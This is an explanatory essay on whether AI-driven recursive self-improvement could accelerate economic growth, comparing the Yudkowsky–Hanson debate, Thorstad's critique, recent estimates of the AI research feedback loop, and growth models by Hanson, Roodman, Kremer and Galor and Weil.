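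It is uncertain whether resistance could last. As an extreme example, MacAskill said people could have bred humans for greater intelligence over thousands of years, but taboos and poor incentives prevented it. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the forum, replied that people also lacked the knowledge to run sound breeding programmes or predict inheritance. The incentives for AI are much stronger because a firm can profit within a year rather than after several generations. A country that refuses AI workers also has to compete with countries that use them, just as a town whose guild banned machines had to compete with towns that allowed them.

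Comparing how much employers use the same AI system in similar jobs under different rules would help show what limits its use. If the law lets hospitals use AI alone to read scans but they still pay radiologists to check every one, the obstacle is probably the technology or the hospitals' own habits. If they stop paying for these checks as soon as the law allows, the law was limiting the use of AI.

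## Improving the improver: a feedback that past transitions may have lacked

AI research is one of the first places where AI could speed up progress. An AI company that uses its latest system to help design the next one is its own customer, so it needs to satisfy fewer people than a hospital adopting AI, which has regulators, insurers and its own staff to consider. Some writers expect the use of AI in AI research to create a feedback that neither farming nor industry had, in which the system doing the inventing keeps getting better.

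A process improves the improver when its products make it better at finding further improvements. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train AI with half as much computing power. Its developer can then train a more capable successor on the same computers, and the successor may find the next improvement sooner.

Some more familiar kinds of progress look similar but happen without improving the inventor's own brain. One invention can make others easier, as calculus did for a huge range of problems. Growth can support more inventors, as farming did by feeding far more people, some of whom had ideas. People can also learn better methods, as when a doctor makes fewer mistakes by learning to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the idea production function, calculus corresponds to a high φ, farming to a larger R and the doctor's method to a higher δ.

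Writers on AI usually call the new feedback "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree on what counts. According to a note from METR (2026), a group that tests advanced AI systems, some people use the phrase for any contribution AI makes to improving AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the loosest definition.

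### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would be something new in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He distinguishes the object level, which is the things being designed, from the meta level, which is the workings of the process that designs them. For most of the history of life, that process was natural selection, and it designed organisms such as cats and butterflies. A better cat did not make natural selection any better at producing cats. He describes the meta level as protected because the products could hardly ever change it.

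Sex is one of the rare exceptions, because it changed how natural selection itself worked. Previously, organisms copied their own genes with occasional errors, and the most successful copies spread. With sex, useful changes from two parents could combine in one offspring. Yudkowsky also counts cells and DNA as exceptions, and points out that biologists organise the history of life around such events.

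In Yudkowsky's account, human history follows the same pattern. Discoveries lead to more discoveries, but the brains that make them have the same parts as the first farmers' brains. He thinks writing and science improve how people think, and are powerful enough to shape history, but have only a shallow effect on the brain. Advice to test ideas by experiment wouldn't help a chimpanzee, and a person who discovers a rule of good reasoning can't rewire their own brain to follow it.

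An AI that understood its own design well enough to rewrite it would remove this protection. The laws of physics would still limit it, but it could improve every part of itself that did any thinking. Yudkowsky compares the difference to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows steadily, but if the speed is always proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. A weak AI could no more improve its own design than a chimpanzee could redesign its brain. Yudkowsky therefore expected self-improvement either to stay flat or, above some threshold, to run away.

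This is also why he would not extend Hanson's series of growth modes to AI. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years, because the drugs would barely change the meta level. He saw no reason to expect a self-improving AI to keep to a doubling time of a month. Hanson replied that he had never claimed all inventions would have the same effect. His estimate covered whatever came next, and he was unsure which inventions would bring which growth rates.

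The theory fails if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky answered that, under roughly constant selection pressure, our ancestors did not need exponentially more time for each step toward human intelligence. This is thin evidence, because it covers only one stretch of progress, which ended at the human level. It can't show how hard the steps beyond that level are.

### Hanson's historical test

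Hanson replied the same day with *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, in which he tried to turn the theory into predictions about the past. He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how much they speed up progress:

1. a new process that does the designing, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or AI
2. an improvement to how an existing process works, such as cells, sex, writing or science
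3. an ordinary invention that opens the way to others.

If this ranking is right, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture. Much smaller ones should have come with cells and sex, and later with writing and science. Everything else, including farming, should have mattered less.

Hanson first checked Yudkowsky's ranking against the fossil record. One account of that record lists five dramatic events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), more complex single-celled organisms (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among those organisms (1.1 billion), and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five belong in Yudkowsky's second rank and none in the first. The arrival of human culture is far less noticeable than any of them. Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, so he concluded only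 that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

He thought the growth record allowed a clearer test. The arrival of humans should have been a much bigger acceleration than farming or industry, but on his figures the three are similar in size, and farming is the largest in both fits he published in 2000. But the figure for humans is the least reliable, because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population.

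The proposed causes fit as poorly as the sizes do. Writing came long after farming, and even then few people could write, and their writing did little to help farmers. Hanson thought it much more plausible that farming had led to writing. He also thought scientific thinking could not explain industry, because it had often appeared before without much effect.

Hanson granted that innovations closer to the meta level are probably stronger, other things being equal. But if the link between meta level and strength is as loose as the record suggests, an AI that can rewrite itself may not cause a dramatic acceleration. It might be able to change its own design but lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

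Yudkowsky first replied that Hanson had read too much into his post. He said he hadn't been thinking about farming when he listed major innovations. Hanson then raised the most damaging question of the exchange, which was why we should expect a future meta-level change to cause an acceleration if past accelerations had nothing to do with such changes.

Yudkowsky answered in November with *Observing Optimization*, where he argued that material growth is a poor measure of how well a process designs things. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy but hunts 20 percent better. It will replace the old kind, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves. Better weapons may likewise not have increased the human population. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but he admitted that biologists had struggled for decades to define progress.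 A parasite called the liver fluke, for example, is far more advanced than a frog if the measure is the complexity of its life cycle.

Yudkowsky also argued that a list of growth modes can't contradict a theory of causes, because it doesn't show where the inventions behind each mode came from. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to other data, or he had no grounds for confidence. Yudkowsky said this depended on the question. He argued that predicting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, but he was asking something much rougher, such as whether progress in AI would happen to fall within the narrow range that produces a smooth transition.

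Yudkowsky is right that output can miss real improvements in design, especially in nature, where food is limited. But this defence makes his theory much less useful for forecasting growth. He wrote that knowledge turns into power only at the end of a very long process, and a theory that doesn't describe this process can't predict when the economy will speed up. Hanson's test is also limited. By Yudkowsky's own account, writing and science barely reach the meta level, so their modest record is weak evidence about an invention that would rewrite all of that level. Nobody has seen such an invention, so we can't learn from history what it would do.

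### When a loop speeds up

The idea production function gives a more exact way to ask whether self-improvement would accelerate. It says that dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ, where A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software. Suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers, and that research effort R rises in proportion to A. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^λ · A^φ = A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). As the software improves, this rate falls if λ+φ is below one, stays constant if λ+φ equals one, and rises on its own if λ+φ is above one.

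In this example, λ is 0.6, so doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 52 percent. If φ is 0.2, λ and φ add up to 0.8, and a tenfold improvement in the software lowers the growth rate by 37 percent. If φ is 0.6, they add up to 1.2, and the same improvement raises the growth rate by 58 percent. Each case in the table starts with growth of 10 percent a year.

| Case (λ = 0.6) | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 40 years | Total improvement by then |
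|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 0.6, research effort fixed | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 11-fold |
| φ = 0.2, effort rises with A | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 19-fold |
| φ = 0.4, effort rises with A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 55-fold |
| φ = 0.6, effort rises with A | 12.5% | 20% | 50% | 3,125-fold |

The first and last rows have the same λ and φ, and differ only in whether better software does more research. In the last row, growth would become infinite after 50 years, so the model would have to stop holding before then.

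A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. In the second row, AI does all the research and the software never stops improving, but progress slows down.

Since β is 1−φ, λ+φ is above one exactly when λ/β, the ratio used in earlier sections, is above one. The estimate of that ratio for the whole economy is about one third, so research on AI would need unusually high returns to meet the condition.

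Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show that a small change can have a large effect when it crosses a threshold. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on how many new atomic splits each split caused, on average. While that average was below one, the radiation rose a little and levelled off. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods far enough out, the average reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes.

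Yudkowsky called the comparison inexact because an AI can't make the same improvement to its code twice. The equation is another reason for caution. If the exponents add up to 0.99, growth of 10 percent a year falls to 9.3 percent after a thousandfold improvement, and if they add up to 1.01, it rises to 10.7 percent. A sum slightly above one would therefore be hard to notice for a long time. Growth would explode suddenly only if the sum were well above one or kept rising.

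The equation also doesn't distinguish better inventors from more inventors. When extra food led to more people, research effort also rose with technology, so the same kind of loop operated without anyone improving the brain. Past transitions therefore lacked only part of this feedback. Farmers could increase the number of minds but not improve them, and each new person took about twenty years to grow up and needed land for food.

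### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improvement to keep accelerating. He says the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960, for instance, a well-known model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

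David Chalmers, another philosopher, had tried to supply the missing reasons. He proposed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's more intelligent contemporaries were far worse at designing computers.

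Thorstad expects good ideas to get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

This is a good argument for a low φ, but diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration, as one of Thorstad's own examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so chip makers needed about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings, to keep up the pace of Moore's law. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is about five doublings for each doubling of research effort, which puts λ/β for chips at about 5. If research effort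 had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated dramatically.

A chip with a million times as many transistors does not do a million times as much research. Thorstad makes a closely related point, probably his strongest. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. But he is right that we can't assume research effort rises in proportion to the underlying technology.

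He also expects bottlenecks. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of the steps in a process but the rest stay as slow as before, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physics sets limits too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad's arguments are weaker against a growth transition than against the singularity he has in mind. World growth of 30 percent a year might require AI that could do most human work cheaply, but it would not require AI that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse, which Chalmers thought possible. A tenfold speed-up in research that then levelled off would fall short of a singularity, but it could still be the largest acceleration since the Industrial Revolution.

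### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate whether AI systems could accelerate progress in AI if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The calculation has three parts.

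1. Each year, AI developers have needed about a third as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. Over a similar period, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year. Software has therefore improved about as fast as research effort has grown, so λ/β is about one, three times the estimate for the whole economy.
2. A threefold improvement in the efficiency of the software adds about seven points to the index.
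3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those seven points must raise research effort at least threefold. This works out at 15 percent more research effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. On these figures, a threefold improvement in software multiplies research effort by only about 1.9, so the loop isn't strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

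This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, below the 9 percent figure. Another estimate, for small models, is that software improves only 1.5 times a year, which would raise the threshold to over 40 percent.

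An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. Suppose AI had doubled research productivity, but the whole gain had come with the last four points. Each of those four would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 would be 4 percent. In their July note, two of the economists involved call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

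Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the gain, using research budgets. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows how much it contributes. An older estimate implies that one more point of capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. Even at the high end, one point can add 15 percent to total research effort only if companies spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI systems as researchers. At the low end, spending the whole budget this way would not quite be enough.

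No company publishes this share, but it is clearly growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used to run its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there spent close to zero on AI coding agents in February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures the researchers' use of AI and doesn't show how much more they discovered.

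### More of the work, but not yet twice the speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the most detailed published account of how AI takes over AI research. It describes early chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for people to copy, then agents that could write and edit whole files on their own. By August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's own software, according to Anthropic's risk report from that month, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That claim is the company's own, and it covers who writes the code, not how fast the research moves.

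If AI did a quarter of a team's work without taking up any of the team's time, the team could finish only about a third more than before. According to Benzinga, Anthropic also concluded in the same risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

One reason is that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the main constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Thorstad's bottleneck. Anthropic could remove it by trusting AI to do the reviewing, but uncaught mistakes would then pass into the next generation of AI.

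Better judgement would also help, and there are some signs of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. However, Anthropic sells the model it tested, and choosing the next step is only one part of research.

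### Spurts, and progress that stays inside AI

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to help with some parts of AI research much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Progress might be very fast at first, but once the second step uses almost no computing power, the whole process is about twice as efficient as before and can't get any better until someone improves the first step.

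Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that works on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that several well-known researchers think AI agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, impressive early gains could be a poor guide to later ones.

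The gains might also stay inside AI research. Software engineering and mathematics suit AI well because a computer can quickly check whether an answer works. Running a care home or negotiating a merger offers no such check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to improve itself. They think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, though an AI very good at research might discover how to make systems that learn quickly in any setting.

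So far the two look far apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. AI research could become several times faster without any visible change in world output for some time.

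AI could also bring about a growth transition without this feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. If AI thinking kept growing at that rate after AI had matched people in ability, research effort would rise extremely quickly even with λ+φ below one. But much of this growth comes from companies buying more chips, so it can last only as long as they can pay for them. The acceleration would then depend on investment, as the growth of factories did, rather than on AI redesigning itself.

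## Fitted curves and models that explain past transitions

A curve fitted to past output gives the same forecast whether AI progress comes from better software or from companies buying more chips, because neither appears in its equation. A forecaster needs a model that includes such causes to estimate what would happen if one of them changed.

Fermi's 1942 reactor shows the difference between a fitted curve and a structural model. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Fermi's team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the radiation rose and then levelled off. Someone with only a fitted curve, an equation chosen because it matches past data, would have expected the same after the next pull. Fermi had a structural model, which is used to derive results from stated causes. He had calculated the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction,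 so he announced before the last pull that this time the radiation would keep climbing, and it did.

Researchers can extrapolate a fitted curve to forecast growth if its underlying causes stay the same. To predict what happens when a cause changes, they can use a structural model, but its predictions can be badly wrong if the modeller has picked the wrong causes.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a pattern in past data can be a poor guide to policy. His example was the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high.

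Suppose everyone expects prices to rise by 2 percent a year, and a factory has agreed to raise wages by 2 percent. If prices rise by 5 percent instead, the factory earns more on each item while wages rise only as planned, so it hires more people. A central bank that has seen this happen might aim for 5 percent inflation every year. But workers would soon expect it and ask for 5 percent raises, and the factory would have no reason to hire more people. The bank would end up with higher inflation and the same unemployment as before.

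In Yudkowsky's summary, something like this happened in the United States. The curve was fitted to data from years when the Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed abandoned that effort to push unemployment even lower, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

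Yudkowsky makes the same critique of extending Moore's law past the arrival of faster-thinking engineers. When he put it to Kurzweil in person, Kurzweil answered on the spot that faster-thinking machines were just what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, because the pace of Moore's law depends on the engineers.

Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then start running on the computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. This ignores the growing difficulty of improving chips, but on the figures Thorstad cites, five doublings of the number of transistors required only about one doubling of research effort, which would stretch the 36 months to about 42. The calculation also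 ignores the time needed to build factories and run experiments, which matters much more. He doesn't believe the 36-month figure, and claims only that almost any reasonable model would predict a speed-up.

His main argument for this is that human engineers could never have kept Moore's law going if the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent a speed-up. The argument holds for chips but not for the whole economy, where each doubling of technology has taken about three doublings of research effort. If λ is one and research effort only doubles when technology does, each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the last. People have still kept growth going by adding researchers.

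The critique also applies to Hanson's growth modes, since their doubling times came from economies run by human brains. Yudkowsky expected Hanson's forecasts to be too low, though he couldn't say by how much. He also raised the obvious objection to his own argument: unlike transistor counts, "difficulty" and "knowledge" can't be measured directly, and other made-up quantities might give quite different forecasts. Economists have since estimated λ/β, which weakens the objection, but their estimates cover only recent decades.

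### Hanson's modes as a fitted curve

Hanson's sequence of growth modes is mostly a fitted curve. He chose the size and growth rate of each mode, and the sharpness of each transition, to match 54 estimates of world output. He reports an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, a curve that accelerates smoothly until it becomes infinite (in 2004, in his fit). But his three-mode model has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has only two or three.

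The formula does have some economic content. If x is the size of the old mode and y the size of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the parameter a determines how quickly the weight shifts to the new mode. If a is one, the modes add up. If a is higher, the new mode replaces the old one quickly, while a lower value makes the change gradual because the two modes complement each other.

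Hanson's estimates of a are 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. These estimates imply that the weight on farming rose from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three doublings of the farming economy. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 doublings at industry's eventual growth rate.

Hanson's interpretation is plausible. Farming and hunting competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting. Better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology. But his data aren't detailed enough to test this, because they give only total output, not separate figures for farming and industry.

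Taken literally, the estimate for industry also implies that in 2020, when the two modes are equal, the world economy is about 1,600 times as large as either mode would be alone. So the modes can't be measurable sectors of the economy. Hanson says that much of the present non-farming economy would have to count as part of the "old" mode.

The formula has no variables for population, land or ideas, so it can't show how growth would have differed without coal or how it would change with AI.

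### Roodman's feedback with random shocks

Roodman's model starts from a feedback in which a larger economy grows faster:

growth rate of output = c · Y^B

Here c is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Whenever B is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(B × the current growth rate) years. Roodman's fitted line reaches infinity in 2047. That is 28 years after his data end in 2019, so the line implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, when the world economy was growing by less than 4 percent.

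Roodman added random shocks to his model to represent events such as plagues and wars. A shock that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In the simulations in his essay for Open Philanthropy, growth takes off before 3000 BC in one run and still hasn't taken off by AD 5000 in some others.

The shocks also make the model easier to test, because they let the model give a probability for every outcome. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and then simulated the years to 1820 many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Under the model, the probability of a miss at least this large in either direction (the p-value) is about 0.1.

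One result with a p-value of 0.1 is weak evidence against a model, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, even though Roodman had refitted the model each time to include the earlier surprise. If the model were right, the chance that three given dates would all come out that high is one in a thousand, and the chance of three in a row somewhere among the fourteen dates he tested is about 1 percent. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

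He also showed that his curve is a special case of standard growth models in which people can invest in technology. In Open Philanthropy's example, an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit of each. Doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large and adds four units of each input, so each rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. With technology fixed, output would have grown at a steady rate, from 1 to 2 to 4.

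This larger model includes causes of growth, so Roodman could change them. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated boom ended in a collapse. A curve fitted to output during the boom would not have predicted that collapse.

Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which may all be in the past. But he has said he knows of no compact theory of such episodes, meaning one or a few equations for how an economy's current state affects the way it changes. In his own equation, growth rises smoothly with output apart from the shocks, so it can't stay level for thousands of years and then jump. Hanson suggests that each new mode needs an economy of a certain size or, alternatively, that a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode. Either idea could explain when a jump happens, but a modeler would still have to supply each mode's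 growth rate.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains accelerating growth with one assumption about food and one about ideas. In the symbols used earlier, output is Y = A · L^α · W^(1−α), where L is now the number of people and W is a fixed amount of land. Land's share, 1−α, is again s. The argument has three steps.

1. **Technology limits population.** People multiply until income per person falls to subsistence. If s is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology can support 3 percent more people. So the growth rate of L is 1/s times the growth rate of A.
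2. **Population drives technology.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology improve twice as fast, and the growth rate of A is δ · L. (This is the idea production function with λ and φ both equal to one.)
3. **Each feeds the other.** Putting the second result into the first gives a population growth rate of (δ/s) · L.

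So the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. If 100 million people grow by 0.1 percent a year, 200 million grow by 0.2 percent. The first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250 and the one after that 125, and the population becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

The model fits the period around the Industrial Revolution quite well. In the figures Kremer collected, world population rose fivefold between 1700 and 1960 and its growth rate rose sixfold. The model produces rapid acceleration without assuming an industrial revolution, though it does not explain a distinct break around 1800.

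The model fits the transition to farming much less well. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, population rose only from 4 million to 7 million, but its growth rate rose 15-fold. Kremer treats the invention of agriculture as another rise in A, so the model can explain why farming led to more people but not why growth sped up so much. Garfinkel traced these early figures to a single speculative paragraph, so they are weak evidence against the model too.

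A structural model can also predict data that weren't used to build it. Kremer's model implies that, among societies with no contact with each other, the ones that started with more people should have progressed faster, and he found that they did. This is good evidence that more people produce more inventions, but it isn't conclusive, because societies with more people often also had more land, and so more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

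Kremer argues that ideas spread between countries, so his theory applies to the number of people in the same network rather than the population of each country. This is his reply to the objection that populous countries such as China and India did not industrialise first. Belgium was richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it had the skills and institutions to use other people's inventions, not because Belgians had invented more. His model is therefore about when growth speeds up across a connected world, and it can't explain why industry began in Britain.

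Kremer also considers what happens if ideas get harder to find. The population growth rate is then proportional to L^(1−sβ), if λ is one. With land's share, s, at one third and β at one, this is L^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but less strongly. With β at 3, as in earlier examples, the exponent is zero and growth doesn't accelerate. If β is 3 and land's share is 0.54, as in England before industry, growth would slow down as the population rose. So Kremer's feedback can explain the past acceleration only if ideas used to be easier to find than they are now, or if something else changed, such as how people shared knowledge.

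The simple version stopped fitting the data in the twentieth century. World population grew by 2 percent a year in the 1960s, when there were about 3 billion people. By 1980 there were 4.45 billion, so the model predicts growth of about 3 percent, but actual growth was 1.8 percent. In a more general version, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and richer people eventually choose to have fewer children.

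This is the Lucas critique applied to a structural model. For thousands of years, extra food reliably led to more people, and then it stopped doing so. But because this link is an explicit assumption in the model, we can see which part failed and what could replace it. Davidson dates the break to around 1880 and argues that AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems could replace people very effectively in both production and research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. That is a new assumption about AI, and population history can't show whether it is true.

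### When schooling starts to pay

Oded Galor's unified growth theory is meant to explain, with one set of equations, why living standards stagnated for so long and why they later rose. In *Population, Technology, and Growth*, Galor and Weil (1998) divide history into three phases, each leading to the next without an outside shock.

In the first phase, called Malthusian, technology improves slowly and population grows just enough to absorb the gains, so income per person stays level. This is close to Kremer's model. But a larger population has more ideas, so progress gradually speeds up.

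In the second phase, technology and total output grow faster. Population growth still absorbs much of the gain, but not all of it, so incomes slowly begin to rise. Faster technological change also makes education more valuable, because people with schooling adapt to new techniques more easily.

In the third phase, parents respond by having fewer children and educating them better. Suppose a family can afford either four children without schooling or two with it. If techniques rarely change, schooling might raise a child's earnings by only 20 percent. Two educated children would then earn a combined 2.4 times as much as one uneducated child, while four uneducated children would earn four times as much. If techniques change so quickly that schooling multiplies earnings by 2.5, the two educated children would earn five times as much, so the smaller family earns more. Educated workers make technology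 improve faster, which raises the value of schooling further. Population growth falls and income per person rises quickly.

This theory comes closest to explaining the Industrial Revolution rather than assuming it. It also explains the fall in birth rates, which Kremer's simple version does not. But schooling fits the later stages of industrialisation better than the beginning. England made school compulsory only in 1880, about a century after the first large cotton mills. Davidson thinks extra output stopped leading to extra people at around the same time as the 1880 law, so the theory's third phase comes at roughly the right time.

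The theory has no separate jump from hunting to farming, since its Malthusian phase covers both. It also leaves out AI, but it suggests some effects to look for. If AI made schooling less valuable, for instance, parents would have less reason to prefer small, well-educated families. The effect on growth would depend on whether AI replaced educated people in research, which the theory doesn't model.

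### What each model explains and what it assumes

| Model | Industrial Revolution | Farming | AI, without a new assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Assumed: the data supply its date and speed | Assumed in the same way | Nothing |
| Roodman | Produces a takeoff, but usually a slower one | Not tested, since the data begin at about the same time as farming | Nothing, though the model predicts explosive growth |
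| Kremer | Produces an acceleration with no distinct break | Enters from outside as better technology | Nothing |
| Galor and Weil | Produces an escape from stagnation | Has no separate transition | Nothing |

Hansen and Prescott's model would fall between Hanson's and Galor's because it explains when people switched to factories but assumes how fast factory technology improves. None of these models produces two separate jumps in growth from one cause, which a common explanation of farming and industry would have to do.

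Kremer's model is more useful than Hanson's formula for thinking about AI. It needs one extra assumption, that AI can do the work of people who have ideas. A forecaster can then calculate what follows and try to check the assumption. Adding AI to Hanson's formula would mean adding another growth mode and guessing its growth rate, which is what the forecaster wants to find out.

### Borrowing the size of past industrial revolutions

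Economists can also take a growth rate for AI directly from history, as Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) did in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* to estimate how AI might affect global warming. They added an AI sector to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, income per person in their model grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100.

They consider two possibilities. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 percent. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent. They found little direct evidence for the second case, so they measured how much growth had sped up in three past revolutions:

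- In the first, from about 1760 to 1840, productivity growth in England rose 2.5-fold, from about 2 to 5 percent a decade.
- In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, growth of world income per person rose 2.24-fold, from 0.54 to 1.20 percent a year.
- In the third, the digital revolution since 1970, it rose 2.08-fold, from 1.20 to 2.50 percent a year.

The average is about 2.3, and 2.3 times 1.8 percent gives 4.1 percent. They then adjusted the strength of AI's effects until the model produced about this much growth.

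The equations do describe causes. In them, AI makes technology improve faster, with diminishing returns, and raises the share of income that goes to capital. But the size of these effects comes from the historical ratios rather than from evidence about AI. So the model can be used to estimate what a carbon tax would do if AI doubled the growth rate, but not to test whether AI would double it.

This is a reasonable use of a scenario for a study of climate policy, but the results depend heavily on the borrowed number. If governments do little to cut emissions, AI that resembles earlier information technology adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100, and AI that resembles an industrial revolution adds 0.8°C. The best carbon tax in 2100 is $291 a ton in the first case and $557 in the second. Ye and colleagues find that AI's economic prospects are a deeper source of uncertainty than its energy use.

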